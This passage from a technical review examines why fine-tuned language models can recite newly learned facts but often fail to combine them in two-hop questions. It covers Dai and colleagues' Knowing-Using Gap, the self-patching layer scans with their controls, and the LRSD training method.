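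This correction damages older facts. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on biographies of 64,000 people, then fine-tuned it on biographies of between 1,000 and 16,000 new people. Its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the model recover, but didn't prevent the initial drop.

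The recall circuits seem to survive fine-tuning, since attention patterns hardly changed. A small feed-forward network without any attention also showed the same collapse when it learned new pairs after 8,192 old ones. This suggests that the new facts overwrite old ones in the feed-forward layers, perhaps through the kind of entanglement that Wang and Sun described. Training on people the model had already encountered caused no such collapse. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 120,000 people who had appeared only rarely in pretraining, its accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

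Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to use a fact that it still stores. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) reports that models answer less accurately after fine-tuning on questions about little-known facts than after fine-tuning on questions about well-known ones. The paper's theoretical analysis attributes this to models learning to ignore the subject's name and give a generic, plausible answer.

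How much a large model forgets probably depends on how many new facts it learns and how closely they resemble the old ones. Zucchet and colleagues trained a small model only on biographies, then taught it new facts of exactly the same kind. Wu and colleagues taught pretrained models far fewer facts, and this affected what the models already knew about the same relations but not what they knew about unrelated ones.

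## Measuring the gap between knowing a fact and using it

Most of the experiments described so far compare recall and use once, after training has ended. Dai and colleagues tested their models after every epoch (one full pass through the training data), which shows when a model learns to recite new facts and when, if ever, it begins to use them. They call the difference between recall and use the Knowing–Using Gap. It consists of a difference in accuracy at the end of training and a delay between when the model can recite the facts and when it can use them.

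### Facts from two knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as subject, relation and object. Dai and colleagues took their facts from two graphs in *STaRK* (2024), a benchmark for retrieving information from such databases. The full biomedical graph links diseases, genes, drugs and parts of the body, with about 129,300 entities and 8.1 million relations. The full academic graph links authors, papers, institutions and fields of study, with about 1.9 million entities and 39.8 million relations. The fine-tuning experiments used a small part of each.

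| | Biomedical | Academic |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 22,193 | 55,149 |
| Relations | 50,653 | 50,092 |
| Two-hop questions | 11,997 | 12,000 |
| Intersection questions | 10,000 | 4,390 |
| Single-fact questions answered before fine-tuning | 3.8–4.9% | 5.0–6.0% |

To write a two-hop question, the researchers chose a chain of types, such as from body part to gene or protein to drug, and drew a path of real entities from the graph that fit the chain. Each link in the path became a training question, and the whole path became the test question. The model trained on the entities in each path, but never on a question that covered a whole path.

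The last row of the table comes from a check that the facts were new. Six models each answered 1,000 randomly chosen single-fact questions before fine-tuning, and none scored above 6.0%. For the patching experiments, Dai and colleagues also removed every item the original model could answer.

This check shows that the models could not recall most of the facts, but they may still have seen them in pretraining. The facts are real, unlike the marriage of Russ and Hay, and pretraining text probably mentions IGFBP3 many times. If pretraining makes a bridge entity usable, these models had an advantage over those of Balesni and colleagues. The advantage can't have been large, because these models got few two-hop questions right.

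### Two training protocols

Dai and colleagues trained their models in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model for 30 epochs on only the facts needed to answer a single test question (two, for a two-hop question). They repeated this for many questions and averaged the results. In the second, they fine-tuned one model on 1,000 facts together and then asked it all the test questions that those facts can answer.

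Training on 1,000 facts is closer to what a developer would do, but training on one question's facts lets researchers identify exactly when a model memorised those facts and when it began to use them.

### The accuracy gap and the time lag

Let $A_{\text{mem}}(t)$ be the share of the new facts that the model recalls after epoch $t$, and $A_{\text{gen}}(t)$ the share of test questions that it answers correctly. The accuracy gap is the difference between the two at the last epoch, $T_{\max}$:

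$$\Delta A = A_{\text{mem}}(T_{\max}) - A_{\text{gen}}(T_{\max}).$$

For the delay, Dai and colleagues define the time of generalisation as the first epoch from which the model answers correctly and goes on doing so for $w$ more epochs,

$$T_{\text{gen}} = \min\{t : A_{\text{gen}}(t') = 1 \text{ for all } t' \in [t, t+w]\}.$$

The time lag is then

$$\Delta T = T_{\text{gen}} - T_{\text{mem}},$$

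where $T_{\text{mem}}$ is the epoch at which the model has memorised all the facts. By default $w$ is 2, so the model has to be right three epochs in a row.

Qwen2.5-3B was fine-tuned with LoRA on the facts for one two-hop question at a time. On average, it memorised the facts at epoch 10.9 and generalised at epoch 16.9, a lag of 6.0 epochs. By the end of training, it answered only 32% of the two-hop questions correctly. If it recalled all the facts by then, the gap between its accuracy on the facts and on the two-hop questions is 0.68.

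The lag is undefined for the other 68% of questions, because a run that never generalises has no $T_{\text{gen}}$. A typical run with this model therefore ended with both facts memorised and the question still answered wrongly, rather than with late generalisation.

An earlier version of the paper also gives the spread of these times for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model memorised the facts for two-hop questions at epoch 7.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 epochs, and generalised at epoch 11.8, with a standard deviation of 5.4. The time of generalisation therefore varied much more from one question to the next than the time of memorisation. For intersection questions, the average lag was only 1.1 epochs, but the model generalised at epoch 7.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 7.0. It probably answered most of these questions almost immediately and a few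 very late.

When a model trains on 1,000 facts, its accuracy on two-hop questions never comes near 100%, so the lag is undefined and the accuracy gap is the only measure. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after fine-tuning with LoRA.

| Model | Biomedical: recall | Biomedical: two-hop | Biomedical: intersection | Academic: recall | Academic: two-hop | Academic: intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
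| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 79.3 | 99.1 | 4.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7 | 11.4 | 79.8 | 98.6 | 5.2 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 77.4 | 98.2 | 6.8 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.4 | 10.2 | 87.4 | 97.5 | 8.2 | 98.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.3 | 12.6 | 81.5 | 97.4 | 6.4 | 98.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6 | 18.2 | 79.5 | 97.5 | 7.2 | 98.2 |

On two-hop questions, the gap is more than 80 percentage points for every model and both graphs. According to the earlier version of the paper, the Qwen models passed 95% recall on the academic facts by epoch 15, but their two-hop accuracy stayed near zero for all 50 epochs. Training them for longer after memorisation did not help, at least on this scale.

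### Full fine-tuning, larger models and more facts

Full fine-tuning memorised the facts in far fewer epochs than LoRA but did not close the gap between recalling facts and using them. When the researchers trained on one question's facts at a time, accuracy on two-hop questions stayed at or below 61%, and generalisation still lagged behind recall. On intersection questions, this lag was markedly longer with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, which had almost none.

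The difference in speed is hard to interpret because both methods used the same learning rate in these runs. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, since it changes the model only through its small added matrices. Some of the difference may therefore come from the rate suiting one method better than the other.

Intersection questions only ask for an answer that the model has already memorised, so the longer lag on them under full fine-tuning suggests that part of a lag can be the time a memorised answer takes to carry over to a question with different wording. The lag on two-hop questions may include this time as well as any time needed to join facts. Testing reworded single-fact questions at every epoch would separate the two.

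Larger models did somewhat better in the biomedical runs with 1,000 facts. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 7.8% to 12.4% in the Qwen models and from 10.2% to 18.2% in the Llama models. Each score is based on about 500 questions, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly ±3 points, and differences between neighbouring sizes could be due to chance. On the academic facts, though, the smallest Llama model had the highest two-hop score. The largest model has only 8 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to much larger ones, although Balesni and colleagues found the same failure in GPT-4o.

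Dai and colleagues also report that the accuracy gap tends to widen with the number of new facts. Qwen2.5-3B answered 32% of two-hop questions correctly after training on the facts for one question, but only 11.4% after training on 1,000 facts. Training on more facts both makes the task harder and removes an easy way to guess.

### Few answers to choose from

In a run on the embryo question, the model trains on two answers, IGFBP3 and Mecasermin. If it picked one at random for the test question, it would be right half the time. Qwen's 32% is below that, and full fine-tuning's best result, 61%, is not far above it.

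A model could also pass the test with an even simpler shortcut. The training question about the second fact and the test question both begin with "Which drug targets", so the model could learn to answer "Mecasermin" whenever a question starts this way, without using the embryo.

Fine-tuning on a small amount of text can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes a model trained on the false statement that mammals appeared on Earth 79 million years ago. Afterwards the model also produced "79" when asked how fast mammals run and how far they travel. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) studies the same effect, called priming, and finds that the probability of certain words before training predicts how strong the priming will be.

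Priming was much weaker for ordinary facts than for facts that contradict what the model knows, and the biomedical facts are probably closer to the ordinary kind. A model that always took the shortcut would also score close to 100% in these runs, so Qwen can't have taken it most of the time. But the shortcut could still account for a good part of the 32%, in which case the lag of 6.0 epochs might be the time it takes to develop. Asking about a part of the body that doesn't express IGFBP3 would help test this, because a model that has joined the two facts should no longer answer "Mecasermin".

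The shortcut works far less well after training on 1,000 facts, because many training questions begin with the same words but have different answers. The 11.4% is therefore the better estimate of how often Qwen2.5-3B joins two facts. It may still be too high, since the scoring accepts any recorded answer and some questions have many.

### Which runs the lag counts

The average lag of 6.0 epochs covers only the runs that generalised within 30 epochs. If training had continued and more runs had generalised, their lags would have been longer than most of those measured, raising the average. The average is therefore best read as the delay for the easiest third of the questions.

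The definition is also stricter for generalisation than for memorisation. Suppose a model first recalls both facts and first answers the two-hop question correctly at epoch 10, gets everything wrong at epoch 11, and gets everything right from epoch 12 on. Then $T_{\text{mem}}$ is 10 and $T_{\text{gen}}$ is 12. The measured lag is two epochs, although the model learned the facts and the two-hop answer at the same time.

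This probably explains only a small part of the lag. In the earlier version of the paper, Dai and colleagues recomputed the lag of Qwen2.5-3B on two-hop questions with $w$ set to 1, 2 and 3, and with required accuracies of 90%, 95% and 100%. The lag never changed by more than one epoch. Varying the required accuracy adds little to this check if the run has only one test question, because accuracy is then either 0 or 1.

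For intersection questions, the accuracy gap has a different weakness, because recalling either of the two facts is enough to answer. The academic results seem consistent with this. The three Llama models scored 98.2% on intersection questions and 97.4% or 97.5% on recall, which would make the gap slightly negative. That difference is about one question out of 166, too small to mean anything by itself. But if models answer these questions as accurately as they recall the facts, the test can hardly measure a separate ability to use facts, so the two-hop questions are better evidence for the gap.

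### How the self-patching scan works

The accuracy scores can't show whether a model lacks the information it needs for a two-hop question or has it in the wrong layer. Self-patching is meant to distinguish these cases.

The idea comes from *Hopping Too Late* (2024), which copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one on two-hop questions that a model had answered incorrectly. This "back-patching" often produced the right answer. The paper suggests that the model had found the bridge entity too late, in layers that no longer contain what the second lookup needs. Dai and colleagues extended the method by copying in both directions and repeating the test throughout training. For the embryo question, the scan works as follows.

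1. They run the fine-tuned model on the two-hop question and store the hidden state of "embryo" after every layer. If the name has several tokens, they store the states of all of them.
2. They choose a source layer $a$ and a target layer $b$.
3. They run the model on the same question again. At layer $b$, they replace the state of "embryo" with the stored state from layer $a$.
4. The layers above $b$ continue as usual, and the researchers check whether the model now gives the right answer.
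5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for every pair of layers.

Written as a formula, with $h^{(a)}$ for the stored state after layer $a$, the replacement is

$$\tilde{h}^{(b)} \leftarrow h^{(a)},$$

and the score for the pair goes into cell $(a, b)$ of a square map. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so its map has 1,296 cells.

The 36 cells on the diagonal, where $a = b$, show what the unmodified model does, because each state is replaced with itself. If the diagonal is blue, the colour Dai and colleagues use for a wrong answer, the model fails the question on its own. A red cell off the diagonal means the model answers correctly when that state is placed in another layer.

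The direction of the copy affects what such a cell can mean. When $a$ is higher than $b$, the state passes through the layers between them a second time. Suppose that by layer 25 the state encodes the fact that the embryo expresses IGFBP3, but layers 15 to 20 link IGFBP3 to Mecasermin. Copying the state from layer 25 to layer 14 would give those layers the input they need. When $a$ is lower than $b$, the state skips the layers in between. A success then suggests that these layers were unnecessary for this token or did some harm.

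Causal tracing needs a run in which the model answers correctly, but self-patching can be applied to questions the model gets wrong, because it uses only the model's own states on the same question. The copied state therefore adds no outside information.

The scan moves states only at the tokens of one entity, so the map will not show any part of the information that the model holds at other tokens, such as those of the relation. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

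### How the map changes during training

Dai and colleagues saved the model after every epoch and made a new map each time. In the earlier version of the paper, they did this for 100 randomly chosen two-hop questions over 30 epochs.

Before the model has memorised the two facts, the map is almost entirely blue. Moving states around doesn't help, because the model doesn't yet contain the information. At about the epoch when it can recite both facts, a red region appears away from the diagonal. The diagonal stays blue, which means the model still answers the two-hop question incorrectly.

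As training continues, the red region grows towards the diagonal. In some runs it covers the diagonal, and the model then answers the question without help. In others it stops growing before it gets that far. Dai and colleagues describe this growth as new knowledge permeating the model's layers. They conclude that fine-tuning first stores a fact in layers that support recall, often very early or very late ones. The middle layers, where they think the model combines facts, can use the new fact only later or not at all.

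They also counted how often the red region was present at the moment of memorisation. Among the runs that later generalised, at least one pair of layers already gave the right answer in 73% of the Llama runs and 63% of the Qwen runs, compared with only 12% and 5% for the untouched models.

These counts are better evidence than the individual maps, which may be especially clear examples. In most successful runs, the model contained states that could produce the answer before the model began to give it. But in about a quarter of the Llama runs and a third of the Qwen runs, no pair of layers worked at the moment of memorisation, even though the model could recite both facts and later joined them. In these runs, the useful states must have formed after memorisation, unless they were at tokens the scan doesn't cover.

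The percentages also depend on taking the best result from more than a thousand attempts per question. If the model has trained on only two answers, a patch that disturbs its first choice may push it towards the other one. Many patches could do this without carrying any information about the facts, so the comparison with patches from unrelated facts is important. The red region may likewise grow only because training gradually makes "Mecasermin" a more likely answer to any question about drugs, so that more patches produce it.

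Part of what the maps show is true by definition. A red diagonal means that the untouched model answers correctly, so the region reaches the diagonal exactly when the model generalises. The experiment also shows that the region usually starts away from the diagonal and approaches it gradually. This gradual approach is less surprising near the diagonal, because each layer only adds to the hidden state. The states in neighbouring layers therefore tend to be similar, and copying one over the other changes little, so cells next to the diagonal will often have the same colour as the diagonal.

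Researchers can't yet use the maps to predict which runs will succeed. Among the limitations listed in the earlier version of their paper, Dai and colleagues say they have no signal from early in training that predicts which facts will fail to generalise.

### Why the growth might stop

Dai and colleagues attribute the halt to the loss. Once the model recites a fact correctly, the loss on that fact soon becomes too small to change the model any further. If the red region hasn't reached the diagonal by then, it stays where it is.

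Suppose the answer is one token, and the model gives the right token a probability of $p$. The gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is $p - 1$, so it shrinks in size from −0.1 at $p = 0.9$ to −0.001 at $p = 0.999$. The model counts as having memorised the fact once the right token is more probable than any other, which happens well before the gradient is this small. Training therefore still changes the model for some epochs after memorisation, and the successful runs generalise during those epochs.

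A smaller gradient does not always mean a smaller step, though. Like most researchers who fine-tune language models, Dai and colleagues used the optimiser AdamW, which changes each weight $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\left(\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon} + \lambda\theta\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat{m}$ is a running average of recent gradients, $\hat{v}$ is a running average of their squares, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. If the gradients become 100 times smaller and stay that small, $\hat{m}$ and $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$ both shrink by a factor of 100, so the step stays about the same size.

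Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, work out when the steps do shrink. One case is when the gradients are much smaller than the constant $\epsilon$ (usually $10^{-8}$), which then dominates the denominator, so the steps shrink with the gradient. They confirmed this by training a small network on modular addition with different values of $\epsilon$. With weight decay, the network's confidence in the right answers levelled off near the predicted value each time.

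The other limit is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so standard software rounds the gradient for the right token to zero once that token's score is far enough above the others. This happens when the wrong tokens' combined probability falls to about 0.4% in 16-bit precision (the bf16 format), or about 0.000006% in 32-bit precision. Even then, the wrong tokens still have gradients, so the updates don't stop completely.

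Whether this contradicts Dai and colleagues depends on the length of the run. With the usual settings, $\hat{v}$ averages over roughly the last 1,000 updates. A run of 30 epochs on two facts makes at most 60 updates, so $\hat{v}$ still includes the large gradients from the beginning. The steps therefore shrink along with the loss, and their explanation is plausible. A run on 1,000 facts makes thousands of updates, enough for $\hat{v}$ to adapt to the smaller gradients. The steps can then stay large long after the model has memorised the facts, so a small loss alone doesn't explain why two-hop accuracy remains low.

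Large steps may still achieve little in an unhelpful direction. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that a network which already answers every training question correctly can lower its loss by scaling up all its scores by the same factor, which makes it more confident without changing any of its answers. In small networks trained on modular addition, they found that the gradient pointed largely in this direction once training accuracy had reached 100%. The scores then kept growing until rounding errors stopped learning.

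Prieto and colleagues tested the idea by removing this component from every update. The networks then learned the general rule quickly, without first spending a long period fitting only the training data. This is strong evidence for the tasks they studied, but the networks had one or two hidden layers or a single transformer layer, and they were trained from scratch. In a fine-tuned language model, the same drift towards higher confidence could explain why the red region stops growing while the weights continue to change. Finding out would require measuring the gradient's direction during fine-tuning.

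Neither explanation accounts for why some runs succeed and others fail. In both kinds of run, the loss falls and the model can become more confident in the memorised answers. The successful runs must either start with a red region closer to the diagonal or move it there faster, before the useful part of the training signal runs out. No training question requires the model to join the two facts, so the loss doesn't directly reward this movement, which may depend largely on how pretraining arranged the entities involved.

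Two results give some indirect support to the view that a lack of training signal holds models back. Zhang, Li and Wu's active forgetting, which raises the loss again partway through training, also improved two-hop accuracy. After ordinary fine-tuning had levelled off, Dai and colleagues made further gains by adding a second loss. It compares hidden states in two layers, so it doesn't vanish when the model recites its facts correctly.

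## Whether moving a representation explains the failure

Dai and colleagues attribute the Knowing–Using Gap to "knowledge–circuit misalignment". They hypothesise that fine-tuning first stores a new fact wherever that lowers the loss most easily, often in very early or very late layers. This would be enough for direct recall, but joining the fact to another would depend on circuits the model already has in its middle layers, which the new fact doesn't reliably reach.

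If the hypothesis is right, then after memorisation some hidden states should already contain the information needed to answer a two-hop question, even though the model still answers it wrongly. Copying one of these states into a suitable layer should correct the answer without further training. The maps that Dai and colleagues made during training partly support the first prediction. To test the second, they ran the self-patching scan on models that had finished training on 1,000 facts.

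### Questions that a patch can recover

The table gives the percentage of two-hop questions each model answered correctly. The best-patch columns count a question as correct if any pair of layers gives a right answer, so the best pair can differ between questions.

| Model | Layers | Biomedical: no patch | Biomedical: best patch | Academic: no patch | Academic: best patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
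| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 7.8 | 44.0 | 4.6 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 11.4 | 54.2 | 5.2 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 12.4 | 50.4 | 6.8 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 10.2 | 31.6 | 8.2 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 12.6 | 40.4 | 6.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 18.2 | 45.8 | 7.2 | 22.2 |

Accuracy rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. The scan recovered 48% of the biomedical questions that Qwen2.5-3B got wrong, but only 11% of the academic questions that Llama 3.2 1B got wrong. On intersection questions, the best patch brought every model's accuracy to between 92% and 100%, though most models already scored high without it.

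Dai and colleagues also plotted the 40 most effective pairs of layers. The useful states came from early or late layers and worked when copied into middle layers. Copying a state into the last layers did not help, probably because the last token has collected its information about the entity by then.

They had expected the late states to work, since a name's hidden state gains information as it goes up through the model. It surprised them that the early states worked too, because copying a state from an early layer to a middle one makes the name skip the layers in between. They conclude that the needed information exists in both early and late layers but doesn't line up with the computation in the middle, so its arriving too late isn't the full explanation.

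But it would be surprising if an early state contained the missing fact, because on the usual account of recall, the layers that the patch skips are among those that add facts to a name. The patch may work because these layers had added something harmful, such as a strong push towards the answer to the first hop. Shi found that fine-tuned models gave that answer in 25% to 56% of their wrong responses to two-hop questions about changed facts, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state.

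Some independent evidence suggests that middle layers have a special role in joining facts. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) estimates how much each part of GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, contributes to its answers to 100 two-hop questions. The feed-forward parts of layers 0 to 10 contribute strongly, as they do in ordinary recall, and a separate cluster in layers 17 to 22 also contributes. The paper suggests only tentatively that this cluster joins the facts. Methods that edit single facts usually change the early layers.

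### The control experiments

Dai and colleagues ran several controls to check that the recovered answers came from the new facts. One control varied the position of the patch in about 500 runs where Qwen2.5-7B had memorised the facts for one question but never learned to answer it. Patching the entity's name corrected the answer in 64% of cases, compared with 40% for the marker at the end of the prompt, 20% for the words of either relation, 14% for a random position and 5% for the marker at the beginning.

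So the entity's name is clearly the best place for a patch. If the researchers searched all the layer pairs at every position, the 14% is also a rough estimate of how often a search succeeds by luck. However, a name often spans several tokens, and the scan replaces the states of all of them, so it changes more of the run than a single-token patch does.

In another control, they replaced the entity's state with that of an entity from a different question, chosen at random. Qwen2.5-3B then answered 18.4% of the two-hop questions correctly, far fewer than the 54.2% with its own states. The other three models scored between 15.0% and 20.7%.

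They also compared patching with chain of thought, which raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 11.4% to 28.8%. This comparison is weak evidence about the hypothesis. Chain of thought gets one attempt, whereas the scan tries every pair of layers and uses the known answer to choose the best result. The scoring also counted a response as wrong if it lacked the label "Answer:", and the models had been trained to give only short answers. On intersection questions, chain of thought lowered the same model's accuracy from 79.8% to 38.7%, so the format or the fine-tuning itself probably reduced its score substantially. The models of Balesni and colleagues, which had practised writing out their reasoning, did well with chain of thought.

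In the last control, Dai and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on a training question, the single-fact question about the embryo, and copied the states of "embryo" into the two-hop question. Across all pairs of different layers, the success rates correlated strongly with those of ordinary self-patching ($r = 0.80$). The researchers take this as evidence that the model forms the useful state as soon as it processes the memorised question, and that the patch transfers knowledge rather than noise.

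The correlation shows that the wording of the two-hop question contributes little to the state, but it is weaker evidence that the state contains the new fact. A token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, and "embryo" follows "expressed in" in both questions. The two sets of states are probably similar, so they would give similar maps even if the patches worked by disturbing the run. Copying in the states of a different body part, at every pair of layers, would help show whether the patches work by supplying the new fact or by disturbing the run.

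### How much a search can find by chance

The control with unrelated entities comes close to this test but makes far fewer attempts. It copies an unrelated state only into the layer it came from, which gives 36 possible patches per question in Qwen2.5-3B. Self-patching tries all 1,296 pairs of layers, of which 1,260 change something. Both methods keep the best result, so self-patching has 35 times as many chances to succeed.

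The difference could matter a lot. Unrelated states raised accuracy by 7.0 percentage points, which is 8% of the questions the model had answered wrongly. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 1,260 attempts would recover about 94% of those questions. The real figure must be much lower, because neighbouring layers have similar states and patches to them tend to succeed or fail together. But the control doesn't show how much lower, so we can't tell how much of the rise to 54.2% comes from the right entity's state.

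Llama 3.2 1B, which has only 256 layer pairs, has the lowest recovery rates in both domains, and Qwen2.5-3B, which has the most pairs, has the highest biomedical rate. This would be expected if trying more pairs raised the recovery rate, although the models also differ in other ways. The scoring also makes success more likely, because it accepts any recorded answer to a question that may have many.

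Dai and colleagues describe the results for the best pair of layers as a diagnostic upper bound. A stricter estimate would choose one pair using half of the questions and test it on the other half. Without that test, the experiment shows that a useful state often exists somewhere in the model, but not that the same misplacement explains most of the failures.

### A second pass through the same layers

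Copying a late state into a middle layer changes its location but also gives it extra computation. If a state from layer 27 of Qwen2.5-3B is copied into layer 18, it passes through layers 19 to 27 a second time, as if the model had 45 layers for that token instead of 36. The extra computation might correct the answer even if fine-tuning had stored the fact in a suitable place.

The experiments in *Hopping Too Late* suggest that this can happen. The researchers used six LLaMA and Pythia models with 6.9 billion to 70 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. For each model, they selected between 202 and 595 two-hop questions that it answered incorrectly despite knowing both facts, such as one about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". They then copied states from higher layers into lower ones.

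Patching the last token of the phrase that stands for the bridge entity ("the performer of Imagine") produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions with at least one pair of layers. Patching the last token of the whole prompt did so for 36% to 62%. In LLaMA 2 13B, the first patch worked best with states from fairly low layers, and the second with states from high layers. Neither worked when it left too few layers for the rest of the computation.

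The evidence is mixed for the paper's explanation that the model finds the bridge entity too late. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first became readable after layer 8.9 on average in questions the model answered correctly, and after layer 11.9 in those it got wrong. It became readable later in the wrongly answered questions in four of the six models, sometimes only slightly, and earlier in the other two.

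The 48% that Dai and colleagues achieved with Qwen2.5-3B falls within the range of these recovery rates, which are based on the same generous definition of success. But these rates come from models that had learned all the facts in pretraining. A high recovery rate may therefore reflect a general difficulty with doing two lookups in one pass, and is not by itself evidence that fine-tuning put a fact in the wrong layers.

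A second pass can't explain all of Dai and colleagues' results. Some patches worked even when they copied an early state into a middle layer, so that the state went through fewer layers than usual. But in Qwen2.5-3B, the model with the highest recovery rate, most of the gains came from copying late states into earlier layers. Extra depth could therefore account for much of the result in that model.

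The division of labour that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found between lower and upper layers suggests why a second pass would help. They tested for this division by fitting a linear formula that predicts the final hidden state from the state after layer 5 of their eight-layer model. The formula worked almost perfectly on single-fact questions, where the upper layers only convert an answer into an output, but much less well on two-hop questions. If a model has stored the second fact only in its lower layers, sending the bridge entity back to those layers could let them retrieve it.

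*Layer-Order Inversion* interprets the same patches differently, without assuming that models work through the hops in sequence. It proposes that a late state copied into a low layer makes up for weak recall there and makes the model more likely to recall entities from the later hop. All three explanations predict that copying a late state into a lower layer will often help, so the success of such patches can't be used to tell which is correct.

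### The wrong layer or the wrong content

Patching a state into the same layer it came from gives the model no extra depth. When Shi patched in the original model's state for "Japan" this way, the fine-tuned Qwen model's accuracy roughly doubled. On these questions, then, the fine-tuned model's own state was in the right layer but represented the wrong entity.

The layer that receives the patch still matters. Shi tried the same kind of patch on models without fine-tuning, using questions outside the test set. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, accuracy rose from 6% to about 20% when one of layers 2 to 10 received the patch, but patching late layers gave no benefit. Naming the bridge entity in the question gave 34% accuracy. A correct state therefore helps little if it arrives too late, which agrees with Dai and colleagues' finding that only some target layers work.

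Shi then varied both the layer at which training pulls the phrase's state towards "Japan" and the target used to represent "Japan". Applying the loss at the layer where the second lookup finishes reading the bridge entity (layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B) gave 62% to 71% accuracy across three models. Applying it where the reading starts (layer 10 in Qwen2.5-7B) gave 57% to 59%. Changing the target made a much bigger difference. With everything else fixed, a target built from the vector that makes the model output "Japan" gave 22% or 23% in the three models tested, and one built from the word's input embedding gave 25% to 27%.

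The same measure also predicted success in models that Shi had not trained this way. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models correctly answered 36% to 45% of the questions where the state for the bridge phrase was closer to the new entity than to the old one in most of the relevant layers, and 14% to 24% of the rest.

These results favour wrong content over wrong location as the explanation, but they concern facts that replaced older ones. When the model answers for the old country, the old fact may be overriding the new one. Dai and colleagues' models had hardly any old answers that could interfere in this way. The equivalent test for them would be to take a state for IGFBP3 from a neutral sentence and copy it to the end of "expressed in embryo" in the same layer. If the model then answered most of the failed questions correctly, it would be able to use the second fact and would lack only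 a proper representation of the protein.

### Why storing facts in order did not help

The misalignment hypothesis seems to conflict with the experiment in which Balesni and colleagues stored marriages in lower layers than birthplaces. If facts fail to combine because they are in the wrong layers, controlling where they are stored should have helped, but the accuracy of direct answers stayed at chance. Three differences between the experiments may explain the conflict.

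The most important difference between the two experiments is probably what the researchers changed. Balesni and colleagues chose which weights would change during training, while Dai and colleagues left the weights alone and moved a hidden state during a single run. Storing the fact of the marriage in lower layers doesn't ensure that those layers produce a state from which higher layers can look up Hay's birthplace. A patch can avoid this problem because the researchers scan combinations of state and layer until they find one that works.

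The scoring also differs. Balesni and colleagues measured what the trained model answers without help. By that standard, the models in Dai and colleagues' experiment also did poorly, answering 5% to 18% of two-hop questions correctly. The large numbers appear only when the patch for each question can be chosen after the results are known. Nobody seems to have run the scan on a model trained on the invented couples, and it might find useful states there too.

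Finally, Hay exists only in the fine-tuning data, whereas IGFBP3 is a real protein. A model may already have a usable representation of the protein and only need to access it. Shi's results on Balesni and colleagues' questions about invented people and real things, such as Nadia and Scala, fit this explanation. Shi's method raised two-hop accuracy from 17% to 49% for Llama 3 8B and from 11% to 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. When the question named the real thing, accuracy was 67% and 66%. With the two extra losses that Balesni and colleagues had proposed, it was at most 22%.

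This success depended on having the original model's state for the real entity as a target. The original model has no such state for Hay, or at least none connected with a birthplace. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a better representation would be enough when both facts are new.

### Training a middle layer to match a later one

Dai and colleagues turned their hypothesis into a training method, layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD). If a late state contains the new fact in a useful form, training can push the middle layers to produce a similar state themselves. The method adds a second loss to the usual one:

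$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LRSD}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{LRSD}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\frac{\lVert h_i^{(b)} - \mathrm{sg}(h_i^{(a)})\rVert^2}{\lVert h_i^{(a)}\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss on the answer, $T$ is the set of tokens in the entity's name, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term. The middle layer $b$ is halfway up the model and the later layer $a$ is three quarters of the way up, so in Qwen2.5-3B the method pulls the state at layer 18 towards the state at layer 27. The stop-gradient, written sg, makes training treat the later state as a fixed target. Training uses only single-fact questions, and the finished model answers without patches.

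The table gives the percentage of two-hop questions answered correctly, averaged over epochs 30 to 50 and three runs.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | LRSD, $\lambda = 0.1$ | LRSD, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5 | 11.6 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 | 13.8 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2 | 14.8 | 15.7 |

With $\lambda = 1$, accuracy nearly doubled in the Qwen models and rose by about 19% in relative terms in the Llama models. At both weights, LRSD beat plain fine-tuning in all 12 comparisons between runs with the same random seed. Recall of the new facts stayed at or above 97.8%. Accuracy on two-hop questions also kept rising after memorisation, when accuracy under plain fine-tuning had levelled off.

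This is better evidence than the scan because the method uses one fixed pair of layers and doesn't use the answer to choose a patch. The researchers chose the pair by its score of 20.1% in one run on Qwen2.5-3B, but the other two runs averaged 18.0%, so the choice inflated the result only slightly. They used the same relative depths for the remaining models without a new search.

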